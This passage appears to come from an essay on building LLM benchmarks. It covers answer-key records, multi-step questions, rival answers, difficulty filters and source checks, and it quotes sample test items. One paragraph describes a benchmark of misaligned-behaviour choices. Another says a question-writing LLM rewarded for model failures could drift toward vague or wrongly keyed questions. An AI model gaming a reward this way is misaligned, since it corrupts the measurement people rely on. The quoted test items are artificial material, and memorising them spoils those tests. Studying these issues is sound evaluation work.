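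When the answer is a list, the key implies that nothing else belongs on it. The key to "Name the snakefly species found in Portugal" becomes wrong as soon as someone finds another species there. It is safer to ask for the species listed in a particular catalogue. Marking each part of an answer separately also limits the effect of one doubtful entry. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, does this for questions with several parts, such as the inheritance tax that each heir owes.

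Multiple choice can hide an unconfirmable answer because the key only has to be better than the other options. In the snakefly question, a solver who knows that three of the plants grow only in New Zealand can rule out every option except nectar and fungus, and nectar is the natural guess for a flying insect. If five models all chose nectar, they would seem to confirm the key even if none of them knew of a single record.

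Questions that combine statements can have the same problem. One question in *JFinBench* asks which two of four statements about company audits are correct, and its six options cover every possible pair. A solver who knows that two statements are false can choose the right pair without being able to confirm either statement in it. The answer key is probably correct because the question comes from an official exam. If a pipeline wrote its own statements, there would be no such assurance, and confirming that two were false would make the other two look confirmed as well.

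The builder can expose this by removing the options, writing the key as a full sentence, and looking for a passage that supports it. For the snakefly question, the sentence is "Published records show adult snakeflies feeding on nectar", and FutureHouse found no passage that supports it.

### What to record with each answer

A builder can catch many of these problems by having the pipeline store more than the answer. This is a full record for the question "How many living snakefly species did Aspöck and Aspöck list as valid in 2013?"

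| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 239 |
| Unit and accepted forms | Species, as a whole number with no tolerance |
| Date | March 2013 |
| Convention | Living species only, not counting the 10 subspecies on the list |
| Passage that settles it | The abstract, which gives 201 species in one family and 38 in the other |
| What would overturn it | A published correction to the list, or a miscount. New species discovered later would not. |

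The last field is the most unusual and probably the most useful. A builder would struggle to name a finding that could overturn the answer key for the nectar question, and would have to leave the field for the passage that settles it blank. Either gap is reason enough to hold the question back until someone finds a source.

As with the paper's identifier, ordinary code should copy the passage that settles the answer from the stored document, because an LLM that has to fill every field may invent something plausible. The builder also needs a rule for changing an answer key after someone challenges it. The audit of *Physics* corrected an answer only when an independent derivation had established the error and a second verifier had confirmed it. For a fact taken from the literature, the equivalent rule is to change the key only when two people have read a source that meets the condition in the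 last field.

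## Joining facts into multi-step questions

A pipeline can extract every fact correctly, store a checkable answer, and still produce a faulty question when it joins the facts. A link between two facts may not hold, or a description used in place of a name may also fit something else. Builders accept these risks because joining is their main way to make hard questions from facts that are each easy to look up.

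### How SciResearcher lengthens a question

*SciResearcher* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes biology and chemistry questions, and includes several of the instructions given to the LLMs. One branch of the pipeline turns published mathematical models into calculation questions. The other, which the paper calls conceptual, joins facts from several papers.

The questions were written to train a search agent. The set isn't presented as an expert-certified benchmark, and postgraduate reviewers rated only a sample of it. A flawed question does limited harm in training, where it is one example among hundreds, but in a benchmark it penalises correct responses for as long as people use the set. The same method could be used to build a benchmark, which would then have the same weaknesses.

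The conceptual branch starts from a seed entity, such as a specific protein or compound. An LLM proposes candidates from existing ontologies (structured vocabularies of a field), and the pipeline keeps those that score well on concreteness, specificity and relevance to frontier research.

An agent then plans three to five searches on the seed and picks a promising paper. A helper agent opens the paper and extracts the evidence. The first agent uses this evidence to write a base question that a single source can answer, usually multiple-choice with at least three wrong options. It stores the paper's title and address, along with the exact paragraph that supports the answer.

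Next, an LLM picks the anchor, the named thing that the pipeline will replace with a description. The anchor must appear in the question but not in the answer or any of the wrong options, because otherwise a solver could find it among the options. The question must also be much harder or impossible to answer without the anchor. The LLM should prefer specific names to general ones, for example "AXL", the name of one protein, to "receptor tyrosine kinase", the class AXL belongs to. If nothing qualifies, the LLM returns an empty entry.

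A new agent searches for evidence about the anchor and writes a second question whose answer is that anchor. The pipeline merges the two questions by replacing the anchor's name in the first with the description from the second. It can repeat this several times, using a new agent each round so that the whole chain doesn't depend on one agent's search path.

One such round has already replaced "enzyme Q" in the manganese question with a description of it as the only one of strain H12's three toluene-degrading enzymes that still works at 90 °C. A second round could take "strain H12" as the anchor. If the new agent found a paper reporting that microbiologists isolated the strain from the mud of a hot spring in Iceland, the merged question would begin "A bacterium from the mud of an Icelandic hot spring breaks down toluene with three enzymes", and the solver would need three hops.

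After the last round, an LLM looks for weak evidence and shortcuts, and the pipeline obfuscates the clues, rewriting them vaguely so that a single search does not find the answer. "The mud of an Icelandic hot spring" might become "a volcanic environment", and "toluene" "an industrial solvent". This makes the search harder, but the description now fits more bacteria.

Zheng and colleagues give an example of a question they think needed more obfuscation. The solver has to give the best conditions for cutting a linker, a small molecule that chemists attach to proteins to pull them out of a mixture and then cut them free. According to the question, the linker leads to about twice as many identifications as an older type, leaves a residue of 181.1 daltons after cutting, and causes no stray modifications. Zheng and colleagues count this as a shortcut because an expert could recognise the linker,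 DADPS, from those properties without finding the first paper.

The same properties also make the answer unique. If the pipeline replaced "181.1 daltons" with "a small residue", fewer experts would recognise DADPS, but other linkers might also fit. If a builder tells the pipeline to obfuscate until nobody recognises the anchor, some questions will probably end up with more than one correct answer.

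### The vitamin question

The example Zheng and colleagues chose for the conceptual branch describes a vitamin and a protein without naming either. A deficiency of the vitamin, caused by a particular antagonist (a substance that blocks it), leads to an acute brain disorder and a fatty liver. The protein has five disulfide bonds at one end, where its relatives have six. Its binding preference for the growth factor IGF-II over the similar IGF-I is more than a hundredfold, and is determined by three of its amino acids, Ser180, Ser181 and Gln182. The question is where the vitamin binds to the protein, and with what energy. The answer key is "ASN-29 with binding energy of -4.3 kcal/mol" (ASN-29 is the amino acid asparagine at position 29).

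The item cites three sources. *Vitamins and Minerals for Energy, Fatigue and Cognition* (2020) is a review by Tardy, Pouteau and colleagues. *Insulin-Like Growth Factor Binding Proteins* (2012) is a review of how proteins in this family are built. The third source is a 2025 paper in *Communications Biology* whose title begins *Pantothenic acid ameliorates hepatic fibrosis by targeting IGFBP6*.

| What the solver starts from | What the solver has to find | Source |
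|---|---|---|
| The brain disorder and fatty liver | Pantothenic acid (vitamin B5) | Tardy and colleagues |
| The disulfide bonds, the preference for IGF-II and the three amino acids | The protein IGFBP-6 | The 2012 review |
| Vitamin B5 and IGFBP-6 | ASN-29 and −4.3 kcal/mol | The 2025 paper |

The pipeline would have built this question in the opposite order, starting from the 2025 paper with a question that named both the vitamin and the protein, and then replacing each name with a description. The first two hops are independent, and the third uses both results. However, a solver may not need both, because anyone who has identified IGFBP-6 can search for it together with the word "vitamin" and will probably find a paper that names the vitamin and the protein in its title.

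The review passage cited for the first hop doesn't entail the clue, although vitamin B5 is probably still the right answer. The passage reports that dogs developed an acute encephalopathy (a brain disorder) after treatment with a vitamin B5 antagonist. It doesn't mention the liver; fatty liver appears in the title of the study it cites, a 1991 experiment on dogs. The question also leaves out the dogs, which turns an effect in one animal experiment into a general statement about what the deficiency causes.

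The second hop depends on an unstated numbering convention. *Serine 204 phosphorylation and O-β-GlcNAC interplay of IGFBP-6 as therapeutic indicator* attributes the preference for IGF-II to Ser203, Ser204 and Gln205. Each number is 23 higher than in the question, so these are probably the same amino acids under another numbering, perhaps one that includes a leading segment that the cell later removes. A solver can work around this mismatch in a clue, but the answer has the same problem. Position 29 in one numbering would be position 52 or 6 in the other, and the question doesn't specify which to use.

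For the third hop, the item should state whether the −4.3 kcal/mol was measured or computed with docking software, which fits a small molecule into a model of a protein and estimates how strongly the two would stick together. As written, the question treats the value as a property of the two molecules. The form of the answer suggests, but doesn't prove, that the value for vitamin B5 came from docking. Laboratory measurements of binding strength normally give one energy for the whole interaction without naming an amino acid, whereas docking studies often report both. For example, *Dynamic Changes in Antioxidant Activity and Ethanol Adsorption Capacity of Sugarcane Vinegar* reports that ferulic acid docks to the enzyme MAOB at −7.9 kcal/mol, with possible binding sites at VAL-235 and ARG-36.

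If the value is a docking score, the answer key gives a prediction where the question calls for a fact about nature. *Hepatoprotective Formula 919 ameliorates hepatic steatosis and metabolic disturbance in NAFLD*, which also reports docking compounds to liver-related proteins, warns that its scores "do not establish physical binding". Scores also vary with the software, the protein model and the settings, so a competent chemist who repeated the calculation could get a different energy and a different amino acid, and the benchmark would mark both wrong.

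The number is also unimpressive. The sugarcane study treats energies below −5.0 kcal/mol as a sign of good binding, and −4.3 doesn't reach that. If −4.3 were the true free energy of binding at 25 °C, the dissociation constant, which is the concentration of free vitamin at which half the protein molecules have bound it, would be

$$K_d = e^{\Delta G/RT} = e^{-4.3/0.593} \approx 0.0007\ \text{mol/L}$$

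or about 0.7 millimoles per litre. That is weak binding. A specialist would want to know whether the vitamin ever reaches such a concentration in the liver, and whether a laboratory experiment had confirmed the interaction at all.

A solver needs none of this judgement. They have to recognise IGFBP-6, which takes some knowledge of protein biochemistry or a good search, then find the right paper and copy an amino acid and a number from it. The question is therefore a reasonable exercise for a search agent, which is what Zheng and colleagues made it for. In a benchmark of expert scientific reasoning, a correct answer would be little evidence that the model could tell a strong result from a weak one.

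### How errors build up along a chain

A chain of facts is sound only if every hop is sound. If each of five hops is sound with probability 0.95, and errors occur independently, the share of sound chains is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so almost a quarter of the questions have at least one bad hop, even though each fact looks reliable on its own. To have 95% of five-hop chains sound, a pipeline needs each hop to be right about 99% of the time.

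Real errors may cluster rather than occur independently. If the same parser damaged all five passages, the hops would tend to fail together, and the share of sound chains could be as high as 95%. The share would be lowest, at 75%, if no chain had more than one bad hop, so assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

The pipeline behind *EvoBrowseComp* seems to be more than 95% accurate per fact. Wang and colleagues extend each question until its reasoning has at least five steps, yet only about 6% of their evidence lists contained an error. If each list had five facts with independent errors, about 98.8% of the facts would have been correct. Longer lists would imply a higher figure.

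Joining facts can introduce an error even when every fact is correct. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) builds questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between things. One chain of facts records that Nufenen Pass is in the Lepontine Alps, and that the Lepontine Alps share a boundary with the Uri Alps. The LLM left out the Lepontine Alps and wrote that the pass itself shares a boundary with the Uri Alps. Checking the two stored facts against their sources would not catch this error, so the checker has to split the finished question into separate claims and test those.

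Reviewers found errors in 86 of 354 *DRBENCHER* questions. Four of the errors were dropped links like this one, and another 19 came from an LLM that overstated or invented a fact. In several biochemistry questions, Wikidata recorded only that chemists had found a compound in an organism, but the LLM wrote that the organism produces it. In another question, the LLM described two unrelated capes as "twin headlands", though none of the extracted facts connected them. An LLM may add such connections when it has to turn loosely related facts into fluent prose, because real ones may be missing.

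Old or incorrect database entries caused the largest group of errors: 30, including 22 in financial questions. Joining facts also makes this problem worse, because a question that depends on five changeable values goes out of date as soon as any one of them changes. Each value's record needs its own date.

### Descriptions that also fit something else

A pipeline that replaces a name with a description starts from the answer, so it can confirm that the answer fits by looking up each clue. For IGFBP-6, the clues are its disulfide bonds, its preference for IGF-II, and the amino acids responsible for that preference. The pipeline would also have to check that no other protein fits. The human genome has around 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a thorough check would have to find at least one clue that each of the other proteins fails.

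For most other candidates, the literature doesn't show whether they also fit the question. If nobody has counted the disulfide bonds in a protein, for example, a search finds no evidence either way. An agent that finds no rival may then report that the answer is unique, when it has only shown that nobody has described a rival in the terms it searched for.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the clues. Suppose a description contains three clues, and each fits 2% of 20,000 proteins. If the clues are independent, the expected number of rival answers is

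$$20{,}000 \times 0.02^3 = 0.16$$

If every protein that satisfies the first two clues automatically satisfies the third, the third clue excludes nothing, and the expected number is

$$20{,}000 \times 0.02^2 = 8$$

The question looks equally well specified whether the expected number of rivals is 0.16 or eight. With an expected eight, nearly all such questions would have at least one rival. With 0.16, about 15% still would, so that isn't completely safe either.

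If obfuscation makes the wording vaguer, so that each of three independent clues fits 4% of proteins instead of 2%, the expected number of rivals rises eightfold, from 0.16 to 1.28. About 72% of the questions would then have a rival. A pipeline that confirms uniqueness before obfuscation has to confirm it again afterwards.

Overlap between clues is easy to miss because each clue adds a new detail. In the vitamin question, one clue gives the protein's preference for IGF-II, and the next says that Ser180, Ser181 and Gln182 determine that preference. Any protein that fits the second clue must also fit the first, so the first rules out no additional proteins. The overlap probably does no harm here because the disulfide clue distinguishes IGFBP-6 from the rest of a small family. In a question without such a clue, a builder could rely on three clues to rule out other answers without noticing that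 one is redundant.

In *DRBENCHER*, Lee and colleagues try to prevent ambiguous descriptions by requiring at least three clues, each from a different chain of links in Wikidata. Each clue has to match both the database and the relevant Wikipedia article. The pipeline then discards questions that an automated check flags as ambiguous. Even so, reviewers judged that 24 of the 354 questions (about 7%) had descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one thing. This was the second most common error, after bad database entries.

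The rule about separate chains helps, but it doesn't make the clues independent. "The capital of the country" and "the seat of its parliament" can come from different chains in the database, yet most cities that satisfy one satisfy the other. The matching rule also doesn't exclude rival answers, since a clue can be true of the right answer and of many other things. And because the same LLM, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the questions and checked them, it may have missed a rival answer both times.

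Wang and colleagues look for rival answers by having six LLMs with search tools each try the question three times, which gives 18 solutions. If more than 80% of these (at least 15) agree on the same answer and it differs from the key, the pipeline discards the question on the assumption that it has several valid answers. This removes the question whether the models found a legitimate rival or the key was simply wrong, so there is no need to determine which happened.

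The rule works best when there is one prominent rival answer. If a question has two valid answers, and nine solutions give the rival, five give the key and four fail, the question stays because no answer reaches 80% agreement. If a description fits eight other things, the solutions will probably be spread among them, making 80% agreement even less likely, so some of the most ambiguous questions could pass most easily. The rule also depends on the models finding the rival, which becomes less likely as the clues get more obscure.

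Human validation didn't fill this gap. The evaluators judged 90.8% of the sampled questions to be clear and consistent with their evidence, and 87.8% passed every test. But Wang and colleagues considered it too hard for people to answer the questions on the open web, so the evaluators worked from the stored evidence. They could therefore catch an unclear sentence or a clue that contradicted its source, but not a rival answer that the evidence didn't mention.

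Questions in *EvoBrowseComp* can use complements, which exclude members of a group and need particular care. "People who have not received the Turing Award" is easy to check because the prize is famous and has a public list of winners. "A researcher who has never worked in industry" is a claim of absence, with the same difficulties as the snakefly question. The clue might appear to rule out a rival answer only because nobody recorded the fact that would keep it in.

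A builder can do more by choosing a smaller pool of possible answers. "Which of the six human IGF-binding proteins has only five disulfide bonds in its N-terminal domain?" leaves five other candidates, and a person can check all of them in an afternoon. For facts in a database, Lee and colleagues suggest a query that returns everything matching the description, though the result will be only as complete as the database. For facts scattered across papers, the nearest equivalent is to give an agent the description without the answer and have it list every candidate it can find. Removing one clue at a time then shows which clues exclude any candidates. A smaller pool makes the question easier, which some builders won't want.

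### Obscure detail and expert judgement

Suppose a pipeline makes none of these mistakes. It is still open to dispute whether a long chain of obscure clues measures anything useful.

The argument for multi-step questions is that persistent searching is a real skill. BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions written by people, was an early model for this kind of test, and Wang and colleagues say it measures persistence and creativity in locating facts that are hard to find. A toxicologist who has to track down every report of a rare side effect needs the same patience with partial clues. Wang and colleagues' own questions do require searching. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of them with web tools and 9.0% without. People who had a browser but no AI assistant solved 22% within two hours per question and gave up on the rest.

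The gap between 46.2% and 9.0% shows that the model couldn't answer most of the questions from memory. The pipeline was designed to produce such questions, since it relies on recent facts and discards older ones that are too well known. But the gap doesn't show that finding the answers takes expertise. The human result also doesn't show whether people failed for lack of skill or lack of time.

One objection to these pipelines is that they select peripheral details. They need facts that models haven't memorised and that one search won't find, but the central findings of a field appear in reviews, textbooks and thousands of web pages. The facts selected are therefore more likely to be details such as the position of an amino acid in one paper. A question about that position is a poor test of expertise in liver disease, because a model can find the number without any judgement about the disease,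 and an expert with excellent judgement may not know it.

The linker question supports this objection. Zheng and colleagues counted it as flawed because an expert might recognise DADPS from its properties. That standard makes sense for training a search agent, which should practise searching. But a benchmark of chemical expertise should reward recognising a linker from its properties, and a pipeline that rejects questions that can be answered this way will remove the ones that best test expertise.

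A long chain of steps doesn't necessarily make a question hard for an agent. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, Zheng and colleagues' agent correctly answered 74.9% of the conceptual questions, though it needed an average of nearly eight rounds of planning and action, or 32 to 38 LLM calls. The computational questions took only slightly more rounds, but the agent correctly answered just 45.1% of them. The calculations did more than the length of the chains to make questions difficult, although errors in the answer keys could account for part of the difference.

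A good reply to the objection would be that persistence in search carries over to expert questions, and Zheng and colleagues report some evidence that it does. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on 149 expert-verified biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Training on the conceptual questions alone raised its score from 8.05% to 10.74%, and on a separate set of 92 hard biology questions from 22.83% to 25.00%. These are gains of only four and two questions, too small to rule out chance. The score on the exam questions later reached 19.46%, but by then the training also included computational questions, two other question sets and reinforcement learning. The trained agent also worked for longer on each question, so part of the gain may come from giving up less easily.

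A pipeline can write hard multi-step questions about well-known subjects. For its geography questions, *DRBENCHER* accepts only subjects with at least 20 linked pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites. One question describes the Zugspitze, a mountain in the Alps, and has the solver use its height of 2,962 metres to work out how a pendulum clock would drift there. Across all topics, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right subject 86% of the time, but no model gave the correct final answer more than about 20% of the time. Wrong or approximate values for properties such as a mountain's height or a company's revenue caused the largest share of failures, 39% to 64% depending on the model, so much of the difficulty was still in looking up an exact number.

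The objection is therefore weak against a benchmark that claims only to test search, but strong against one that claims to test expert reasoning. But even in a search benchmark, obscure facts cause problems because they have fewer independent sources, competing answers are harder to rule out, and fewer reviewers can confirm them. Builders who want long searches have to do more checking to reach the same reliability.

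The vitamin question could test judgement if the builder supplied the facts that the solver now has to search for. The builder would name vitamin B5 and IGFBP-6 and state that a docking program had predicted a binding energy of −4.3 kcal/mol. The question would then have two parts: what dissociation constant that energy implies at 25 °C, and which laboratory measurement would test the prediction. The constant can be calculated, but the second part has several good answers, such as calorimetry or surface plasmon resonance, so the builder would need a rubric to mark it.

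## Keeping only the questions that models fail

A question built from a long chain of facts isn't always hard, so many builders also use a difficulty filter, which keeps only the questions that chosen models fail. This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

### How the filter multiplies errors

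Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. A model can match a wrong key only by giving the same wrong answer as the question-writer. If models do that 2% of the time, they fail 49 of the 50. If they also fail 190 (20%) of the 950 questions with correct keys, the filter keeps 239 questions, and about 20% of those have a wrong key.

A year later, the builder tests stronger models on the same 1,000 items, and they fail only 5% of the sound ones. The filter keeps about 48 sound items and the same 49 items with wrong keys, so about half of the remaining items have wrong keys. The pipeline made no more mistakes than before, but the filter discarded most of the sound items because the stronger models solved them.

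Bayes' rule gives the general result:

$$P(\text{wrong key} \mid \text{models fail}) = \frac{ec}{ec + (1-e)s}$$

Here $e$ is the share of items with wrong keys before filtering, $c$ is the share of wrong-key items that the models fail, and $s$ is the share of sound items that they fail. The filter multiplies the odds of a wrong key by $c/s$.

The calculation assumes that answers are marked correctly. If the judge rejects "Mn" when the key is "manganese", a question the model solved counts as failed. The calculation also assumes that 5% is the error rate of the whole pool. A builder who estimated that rate from easy items would probably guess too low, since question-writers tend to make more mistakes on hard material. Finally, the calculation counts only wrong keys, but the filter also favours items with several valid answers, because a model fails if it gives a valid answer that isn't the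 key.

The 98% is the least certain number. Models may give the same wrong answer as the key because they relied on the same misleading page as the question-writer, as could happen with the ampule slide, or because the LLM that wrote the key is also one of the models tested. The filter then discards some questions with wrong keys because they look too easy.

| Models fail sound items | Models fail wrong-key items | Wrong keys after filtering |
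|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 20.5% |
| 5% | 98% | 50.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 34.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.0% |

Even if models give the same wrong answer as the key on half of the questions with wrong keys, the filter more than doubles the error rate. The increase disappears only when models fail sound questions as often as those with wrong keys.

Requiring several models to fail a question makes the filter stricter. If three models each failed 20% of sound questions independently, only 0.8% of those questions would be kept, compared with 94% of the questions with wrong answer keys. Wrong keys would then make up 86% of the filtered set. Real models tend to fail the same hard questions, so the true share would be lower.

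### Evidence from image labels

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large set of photographs whose labels serve as the answer key. People have relabelled all 50,000 images in its validation set, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that any filter would keep.

Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, but the rate was 28% among images that one older network misclassified. Sixty-six models all failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

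The typical classifier failed 53% of the wrongly labelled images, far below the 98% in the example above. Many of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they may have learned to make the same labelling mistakes. An LLM writing a short answer to an unfamiliar question probably matches a wrong answer key less often, which would make the effect stronger.

A smaller image set, CIFAR-10, resembles the case with stronger models. Only 0.8% of its labels are wrong, but the best classifier also fails only 0.8% of the images. When Guo kept only images that several of the more accurate classifiers failed, the strictest filters left 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled.

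Errors didn't accumulate in two published benchmarks built from model failures. One annotator who checked 200 images from ImageNet-A found wrong labels on 10% of those they could judge, about the same as in ImageNet, but could not judge 60 of them. In AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures, annotators disagreed about the answers less often than in a similar ordinary benchmark. After the models failed, ImageNet-A's annotators selected clear pictures of single objects, and AdVQA's builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid. This cleaning probably kept errors from accumulating, although Guo proposed that explanation for AdVQA only after seeing the result.

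### How Humanity's Last Exam admitted questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* reports that contributors to the exam had to test each question on several frontier models before submitting it. Every model had to fail an exact-match question, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question, since a model might guess correctly. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more options. Human reviewers saw only questions that had passed this test, and they didn't have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

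The organisers had good reason to filter, since they wanted a test that could still separate leading models, which already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The filter also saved reviewers from reading some 57,000 attempts that models could already solve. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". When models later answered some admitted questions correctly, the organisers kept those questions instead of filtering again. That was wise, because another round would have removed sound questions faster than ones with wrong answer keys.

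The formula gives a rough idea of what the reviewers faced. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts got past the models, or 19%. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong key and 98% of those got through, wrong keys would have made up

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.98}{0.19} \approx 26\%$$

of the questions that reached review. The 5% is only an illustration, and some attempts were probably rewrites of the same question. But reviewers who expected roughly the error rate of an ordinary exam would have been badly mistaken.

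FutureHouse argues that rewarding questions that models fail led to "gotcha" questions, which confused the people who wrote and reviewed them. The prizes were $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

FutureHouse gives the example of a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, for which the keyed answer is oganesson. It calls this trivia rather than PhD-level research, and adds that theory predicts oganesson to be a solid, not a gas.

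A model that considers only naturally occurring elements will probably answer radon, and the exam will mark it wrong. The question is hard because its writer counted a few short-lived laboratory atoms as part of the Earth. Adding the words "naturally occurring" would make the question easy, and the filter would reject it. A contributor who wants the question accepted therefore has a reason to leave it ambiguous.

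FutureHouse's explanation and the Bayes calculation are compatible. A reward for defeating models could raise the share of bad questions among those written, and the filter would then raise it further. The filter would have this effect even if every contributor wrote in good faith. To measure the separate effects of the reward and the filter, someone would have to audit a sample of the rejected questions, which models answered correctly.

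### Dropping the hardest items

Some builders treat extreme difficulty as a warning that an item may be faulty. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that tests how well LLMs judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, with one flaw, such as an invented answer, planted in one turn of one conversation. The judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. The answer key records what the pipeline told the writing LLM to do, so it can be wrong if that LLM planted the flaw badly or accidentally added a second one.

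Automated checks reduced 1,200 pairs to 821. The team then ran 21 judges and dropped 118 pairs on which all of them succeeded or all of them failed. These pairs can't help to rank the judges, and Tang and colleagues note that the ones everybody failed probably have wrong keys. They gave each of the remaining 703 pairs a difficulty rating, using a model in which the chance of a correct judgment is

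$$P = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

where $a$ is the judge's strength and $d$ is the pair's difficulty. A pair that defeats even strong judges gets a high rating whether its key is right or wrong.

The researchers inspected a random 120 of the 703 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or didn't match their keys. These were concentrated among the pairs with the highest difficulty ratings. The team therefore drops the hardest 5% from the published set and recalculates the cutoff whenever the set of judges changes. It accepts that this also removes the pairs most useful for telling strong judges apart.

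A training experiment also suggested that the hardest pairs are more likely to have wrong answer keys. A small model trained on the easiest 60% of pairs scored more than twice as high as one trained on the same number of pairs from the hardest 20%. This is weaker evidence than the audit, since a small model might learn little from very hard examples even if every key were correct.

The cut probably leaves many flawed pairs in place. If 17 in 120 (14%) is typical, about 100 of the 703 pairs were flawed. The team removed the 17 it had found and then the hardest 5% of the rest, which was 34 pairs. Even if all 34 were flawed, about 49 flawed pairs would remain among the 652 published, or roughly 7.5%. The sample is small, so the real number could be quite different.

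Wrong answer keys may not matter much for ranking judges. When Tang and colleagues put the hardest 5% back, the ranking barely changed and the top ten stayed in the same order. Guo found something similar in ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark built from model failures. About 32% of the images it took from ImageNet had no correct label, but correcting them moved the top ten models by at most two places. Wrong keys do more harm when people use a score to judge how far a model is from expert level, because every model loses points it should have earned.

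### Telling the writer which questions were solved

An LLM can also use the filter's results to write harder questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pipeline that does this to produce training data. An LLM extracts passages from scientific and other documents and writes a batch of questions from a small group of passages. A smaller model tries to answer them without seeing the passages. The pipeline then gives the LLM the questions that the smaller model solved and prompts it to write a harder batch.

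At first, the team just told the writer to make the questions hard, which barely helped. They got better results by listing the solved questions and asking whether an expert could answer them using only general knowledge.

This loop rewards the writer for any question that the smaller model fails. The writer can produce such questions by requiring deeper reasoning, but also by choosing a more obscure detail, wording the question vaguely or recording a wrong answer. The LLM can do this unintentionally. For example, if vague questions survive more often, the feedback will push later batches towards vagueness.

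As a partial safeguard, the pipeline has the smaller model answer each question twice, with and without the supporting passages. The team most values questions that the model answers correctly only with the passages. A question with a wrong answer key will usually fail this test, because a model that reads the passages correctly won't match the key.

The test does not filter out obscure questions and may favor them, because a question that is impossible without the passage and easy with it often asks for a detail that nobody would know. The prompt about experts also encourages obscurity, because it treats a question as too easy if an expert could answer it from general knowledge. This standard, like Zheng and colleagues' objection to the linker question, suits training data better than a benchmark of expertise.

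### Keeping hard questions without the errors

For a fixed set of items, filtering first gives the same result as verifying first, which is the usual advice. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong keys. If it runs first, it leaves 10 of the original 50 wrong keys, and the filter then keeps about 10 wrong keys and 190 sound items. If the filter runs first, the check removes 39 of the 49 surviving wrong keys and also leaves 10. With filtering first, the builder has to check only 239 items instead of 1,000.

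The order does matter for the error rate that a builder reports. About 1% of the keys are wrong after the early check, but 5% are wrong after the filter, or 17% with the stronger models. A builder who measures errors before filtering and quotes that figure for the finished benchmark will report far too low a rate. The order matters even more in a feedback loop, where verification should come first so that the writer isn't rewarded when a model fails a question because the key is wrong.

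Builders can also require that some solver matches the answer key when it has the sources. Suppose that, for the 239 items in the first example, a solver with the sources matches 90% of the correct keys and 10% of the wrong ones. About 171 items with correct keys and 5 with wrong keys remain, an error rate of 3%. If the passages are misleading and the solver matches half of the wrong keys, the error rate is 13%. The rule also removes sound questions that are hard even with the sources, which may be the best tests of reasoning.

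*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does the opposite and rejects questions that models fail. Its questions are multiple-choice, and one option represents misaligned behaviour. It runs each question ten times on three frontier models and rejects it if any of them picks that option more than 20% of the time, on the grounds that the question is probably ambiguous. This rule removes many bad questions, but it also removes sound ones that are hard for models, which biases the benchmark towards easier questions.

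Having a person review every question that all models fail avoids both biases, as long as the reviewer has time to check the answer properly. Land and Bikel treat unanimous disagreement with the answer key as a sign of error, but they warn against changing keys automatically, because strong models sometimes agree on a plausible wrong answer. If a benchmark has an admission rule like that of Humanity's Last Exam, all models fail almost every question, so a person has to review nearly the whole set. The list gets shorter after release as new models solve some of the questions. Their keys become more credible, and the questions that remain unsolved seem more likely to have a wrong key.

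Guo shows that a set can stay hard after this kind of review. On 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 models had failed, a separate group of 36 models scored 22%. The same 36 models scored 44% on the 444 of these images that both earlier relabellings agreed showed only the labelled object. Bad or ambiguous labels had therefore caused a good part of the apparent difficulty, but plenty of real difficulty remained. The drawback is that fewer than one image in twelve met this standard.

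A builder can avoid selecting on failure by defining difficulty by the steps a question requires. Another pipeline in *K2-Horizon* has the LLM write a solution plan in which each step uses the evidence or an earlier step. It rejects a question if the plan is too short, if the final answer doesn't depend on every step, or if the LLM copied the answer from the evidence. These rules don't favor questions with wrong answer keys. But each extra step can introduce an error, and a six-step plan doesn't prove that a solver needs all six steps. The builder still has to run models on the finished questions to find out whether they are hard, but can report the results without using them to decide which questions to keep.

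## Checking each question against its sources

A difficulty filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, so the builder has to check the surviving questions against their source documents. Some checks take a few lines of code, while others take hundreds of LLM runs per question. The checks that need the least compute should come first, since there is no point in testing the reasoning of a question whose source paper is missing.

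### The document and the quotation

The easiest check is whether the cited document exists and the pipeline has its text. Ordinary code should look up the identifier in an index such as PubMed, because LLMs are bad at judging whether a reference is real. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test in which 13 models with online search judged whether each of 100 references was valid. Half were invalid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56% only because it rejected almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

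A document may exist but have no usable text. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) looked for 412 cited papers and retrieved 95% of the abstracts but only 81% of the full texts. Parsers also damage the text they extract. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) dropped 27 questions because a source paper had a section longer than 70,015 characters, a sign that the parser had run the main text and the appendix together. A length check like this catches large parsing errors but misses small ones, such as a lost footnote.

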